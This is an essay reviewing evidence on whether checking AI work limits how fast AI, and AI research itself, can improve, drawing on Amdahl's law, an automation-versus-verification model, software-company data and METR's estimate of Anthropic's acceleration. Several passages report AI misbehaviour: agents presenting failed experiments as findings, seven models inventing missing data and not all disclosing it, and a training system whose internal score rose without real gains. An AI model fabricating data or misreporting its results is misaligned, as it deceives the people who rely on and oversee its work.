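The slowdown claim is about rates. If AI speeds up the writing of programs but not the checking, then checking takes a growing share of the time and limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose that checking takes a fraction c of the time on a project and building takes the rest. If building becomes b times faster and checking becomes v times faster, the whole project becomes

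1 / ((1 − c)/b + c/v)

times faster. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. In the examples below, checking starts out as 20 per cent of the work.

| Building | Checking | Whole project |
|---|---|---:|
| 10 times faster | no faster | 3.6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | no faster | 4.8 times faster |
| instant | no faster | 5 times faster |
| 10 times faster | takes 20% longer | 3.1 times faster |
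| 10 times faster | 4 times faster | 7.7 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 4 times faster | 17 times faster |

If checking takes 20 per cent of a project's time and building takes the rest, making only building ten times faster would raise checking's share to 71 per cent. Checking would then be the main obstacle, although projects would be finished 3.6 times as fast as before. Making building another ten times faster would help about as much as making checking 1.5 times faster.

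A project that the formula limits to a fivefold speedup can still reach any level of ability, given time. With instant building, the project would be slower than it was at the start only if checking took more than five times as long as before. That could happen if programs became much harder to check as they grew, but the formula gives no reason to expect it.

The formula also assumes that people who no longer need to build spend their time checking and keep checking everything. Evidence from software companies casts doubt on both assumptions.

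### Deploying work that nobody has checked

Arbon expected self-improving machines to wait for their tests, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect people to go ahead without waiting for verification. Their economic model, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result.

In the simplest version, i is a task's rank, from 0 to 1, by how hard it is to automate, and K is the available computing power and reusable knowledge. Automating a task costs i/K, and companies automate it when this cost is below the human wage w. If machines are cheaper than people for 30 per cent of tasks, doubling K raises that share to 60 per cent.

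Verifying a task costs

w · t / S,

where t is the time until the truth about the result comes out and S is the verifier's experience. For a compiler error, t is milliseconds, and for an investment in a new company it is years. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, has enough experience to cut the effective wait to a tenth, and has a budget of $500 per task. The expert can then verify tasks whose results become clear within 50 hours. More computing power does not change that number.

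The two costs divide tasks into four groups:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As K grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, including some that no one can afford to verify, so the Runaway Risk Zone expands. Companies use AI for these tasks without verifying the work because they bear only part of the harm. For example, if a check costs $100 and prevents an average of $300 in damage, society gains. But a company that would pay only $60 of that damage saves money by skipping the check.

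Catalini and colleagues estimate the resulting waste as

(1 − τ) · (1 − s) · L,

where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures from 0 to 1 how well the agents do what people want. With τ at 0.9 and s at 0.6, the waste is 4 per cent of the agents' work. If s falls to 0.3, it rises to 7 per cent. The model also contains a reason for verification to get more expensive. People gain the experience to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over the routine tasks that beginners learn from, S falls. At a fixed wage, halving S doubles the cost of every check.

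Catalini and colleagues assume that verification lags behind automation, and their model shows what would follow. Computing power appears in their formula for automation but not in the one for verification. They do consider AI systems that check other AI systems, which would make verification cheaper as computing grows. But they expect correlated errors to create false confidence, and they represent this with a large penalty that they do not estimate from data. Their definitions also favour the conclusion. Once a check becomes measurable, as with an automatic software test, they count it as execution, not verification, so "verification" always means the checking that machines have not taken over.

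They acknowledge that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. Finding out how much of AI development is like this, and whether companies really do skip checks, requires measurement.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests written by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

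The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of this rise was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure, though other methods gave smaller effects.

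The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, because the total tripled while the share with comments nearly halved. If the company had still required comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, and its reviewers had commented on no more than they did, the total could have grown only roughly 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. The company avoided this slowdown by checking less, and the number of changes that no person reviewed at all grew about ninefold.

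Catalini and colleagues predicted this, but He and colleagues found no sign of the predicted damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, or human reviewers had never caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault and traces it, and neither measure shows whether code is getting harder to maintain.

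When people did review AI-written changes, the time from first review to merge was about 20 per cent longer than for similar changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers wrote slightly more comments on them but did not ask for more rounds of revision. The company had unusually good conditions for AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. In code that predated 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

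### When it is safe to skip a check

Skipping checks is sensible if errors are rare enough or do little enough harm. If a check takes 20 minutes and always finds the error, and an error that gets through wastes 600 minutes, checking saves time only when more than one draft in 30 is wrong. Someone has to know the error rate to decide whether to check.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested what happens when the assumed error rate is wrong. The true rate was 30 per cent. When the instructions gave that figure, the reviewer looked up at least some of the facts in all 40 reviews. When they gave 3 per cent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases instead of none. Using the times set in the experiment, less checking saved 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work. The failures came from a lack of effort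 rather than ability, because looking up a line that exposed the error always led to a correction.

The paper recommends a version of the 3/n rule for deciding when to stop reviewing a kind of task. If people can accept errors in one draft out of 30, they should first check about 90 drafts without finding an error. If they can accept only one in 10,000, they need to check 30,000. A company can therefore safely stop checking routine work soon, but it needs far more evidence about rare, serious errors. The count has to start again when a new model replaces the old one, as it does when software is repaired.

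### From code to finished software

Checking is one of several stages between writing code and having a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of AI's effect remains after each stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocomplete to agents that work alone.

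| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code thus led to 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. A simple version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let X be the output of the earlier stage and H the human effort at the next one, both equal to 1 at the start. With equal weights, the next stage produces

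(½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even if X becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 per cent. But if people also double their effort at this stage, output becomes 2.3 times what it was.

The result is more pessimistic than the bottleneck formula because it holds human effort at each stage fixed, whereas the formula lets people move from building to checking. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer advised companies to put more resources into the final stages, such as merging and releasing (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Part of the slowdown therefore comes from how companies organise work, which they can change.

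The study does not separate checking from the other work people do before a release, such as deciding what to build, adjusting it for users and polishing it. One release may now contain more features than before, so the number of releases may understate progress. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. They cannot tell whether the apps were poor or people had not discovered them. If use is limited by how much time people spend on apps, better checking would do little to raise it.

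### Agents that do AI research

Software companies are mainly an analogy in this argument. Recursive self-improvement depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and research results are harder to judge than pull requests.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the questions, then graded the agents' papers.

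The agents did all the engineering without human help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote complete papers. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on data sets that were too small, given up on the ideas and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

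These failures happened despite checking. A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. In terms of the earlier model of an unreliable gate, the gate worked, but too few of the proposals were good. Kirgis and colleagues warn that this evidence is limited, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

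The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues could not include more because each review took an expert days. By contrast, an early system called The AI Scientist produced machine-learning papers for about $15 each, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). When papers cost so little to produce, nearly all the work of finding a good one is reading the others. Fabricated results make that reading slower. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which seven leading models all invented data when the data they needed were missing, and differed only in whether they disclosed it.

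### How fast AI companies are improving their models

AI companies publish some figures on how much of their own research AI does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to a company essay cited by Chen and colleagues. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the work counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). These figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of the research.

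METR published a more direct estimate in November 2026, after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

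Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If part of the work had sped up 12 times and the rest not at all, an overall speed-up of 1.9 would mean, by the bottleneck formula, that the unchanged part had originally taken about 48 per cent of the time. The calculation is only illustrative, because 12 was the highest estimate and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Besides checking, the unchanged part would include tasks such as choosing research directions and waiting for experiments to run.

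Computing power may be the more important bottleneck. Chen and colleagues describe a study of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, in which Whitfill and Wu examined whether more research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. In one version of their model it can, so adding AI researchers could speed up progress even without more computing power. In another version, which accounts for the growing size of the largest experiments, it cannot. Faster checking would then ease the shortage of computing power only where it made some experiments unnecessary.

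Outsiders cannot verify most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed much of it from the published report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The comparison period may have been unusually slow. Even so, the estimate does not support the idea that checking had halted progress. Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, so the models were improving faster than before while people made many of the judgements that checking requires.

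METR's 50% time horizon for the best agents also more than quadrupled within 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, although the later figure is very uncertain and the 80% horizon grew much less. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon late in 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Leading models were therefore still improving on standard tests, but these too consist largely of tasks with answers that are easy to check.

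### Cheap and expensive answers

If AI has a ceiling near human level, progress in any field should slow as systems approach the ability of the best people. If a lack of good checks holds systems back instead, progress should depend on how easily a field's answers can be checked.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on AI self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 and found the second pattern. They rank the signals that systems use to judge their own progress, from most to least reliable:

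- formal checkers, such as programs that verify proofs;
- running the result, as in software tests;
- learned judges, such as language models that grade answers;
- the system's own confidence in its answer.

Systems that relied on signals near the top of the ranking showed the strongest improvement. Every method of self-improvement replaces human judgement with some signal, and Chen and colleagues argue that the method's ceiling is "exactly the quality of that substitute". They present the ranking as a pattern they noticed, not a law they measured. Research may also be concentrated where checking takes little effort, because experiments there are quicker to run and publish.

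One experiment in the survey isolates the effect of an outside check. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without outside information, the amount of change between rounds fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded their earlier answers. A single verification step in the third round restarted their progress.

AI has surpassed human experts in several cases where results are easy to check. FunSearch, a system that writes programs and scores them automatically, found mathematical constructions that improved on the best known. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. People had searched that code for years. An engineer can usually confirm a reported flaw by triggering it. Such systems also make checking faster, which raises v in the bottleneck formula.

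The training of AI models is partly a field of this kind. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. People chose the goal, but over several weeks the system proposed changes to the data and methods, started the training runs and decided which changes to keep without human involvement. It came eighth among about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. During the run, its internal score rose to record levels while its results on the outside test did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a record internal score as a warning sign, which it could do only because it had an outside test for comparison.

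The choice of goal is much harder to check. A research direction may take years to prove worthwhile, and by then nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced. In another study from the survey, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had rated. The models were consistently too optimistic, and the researchers concluded that nobody should rely on them alone to screen proposals. Robotics work is also harder to check than programming, because a robot has to act in the physical world, where trials are slow and can break things.

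Arbon's argument about human judgement therefore seems to describe a real difficulty, but it does not explain why AI would stop at human level. In fields where results are easy to check, systems have passed that level. In open-ended research, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not reach it because their own judgement was poor. If superhuman work ever appears in such fields, people may find it hard to recognise, since human opinion is the main standard there. A lack of measured progress above human level would then be weak evidence that progress had stopped.

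How much this slows AI development depends on the mix of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. If most of it is improving scores, companies could make a lot of progress with easy checks before the lack of research judgement held them back.

### Delays that developers choose

Developers may also slow down on purpose because they cannot show that a capable system is safe. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. METR was studying Anthropic at the time and found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved.

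In these cases, the concern is that the systems can do too much. Restricting who may use a model also leaves its abilities unchanged. The slowdown comes from a decision that the remaining uncertainty is too dangerous, so its length depends on what evidence people demand and whether competitors also wait. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect short delays, because a company that waits pays the full cost while others share the benefit. They propose making companies pay for the harm their systems cause, which would give them a reason to spend more on checks and wait for the results.
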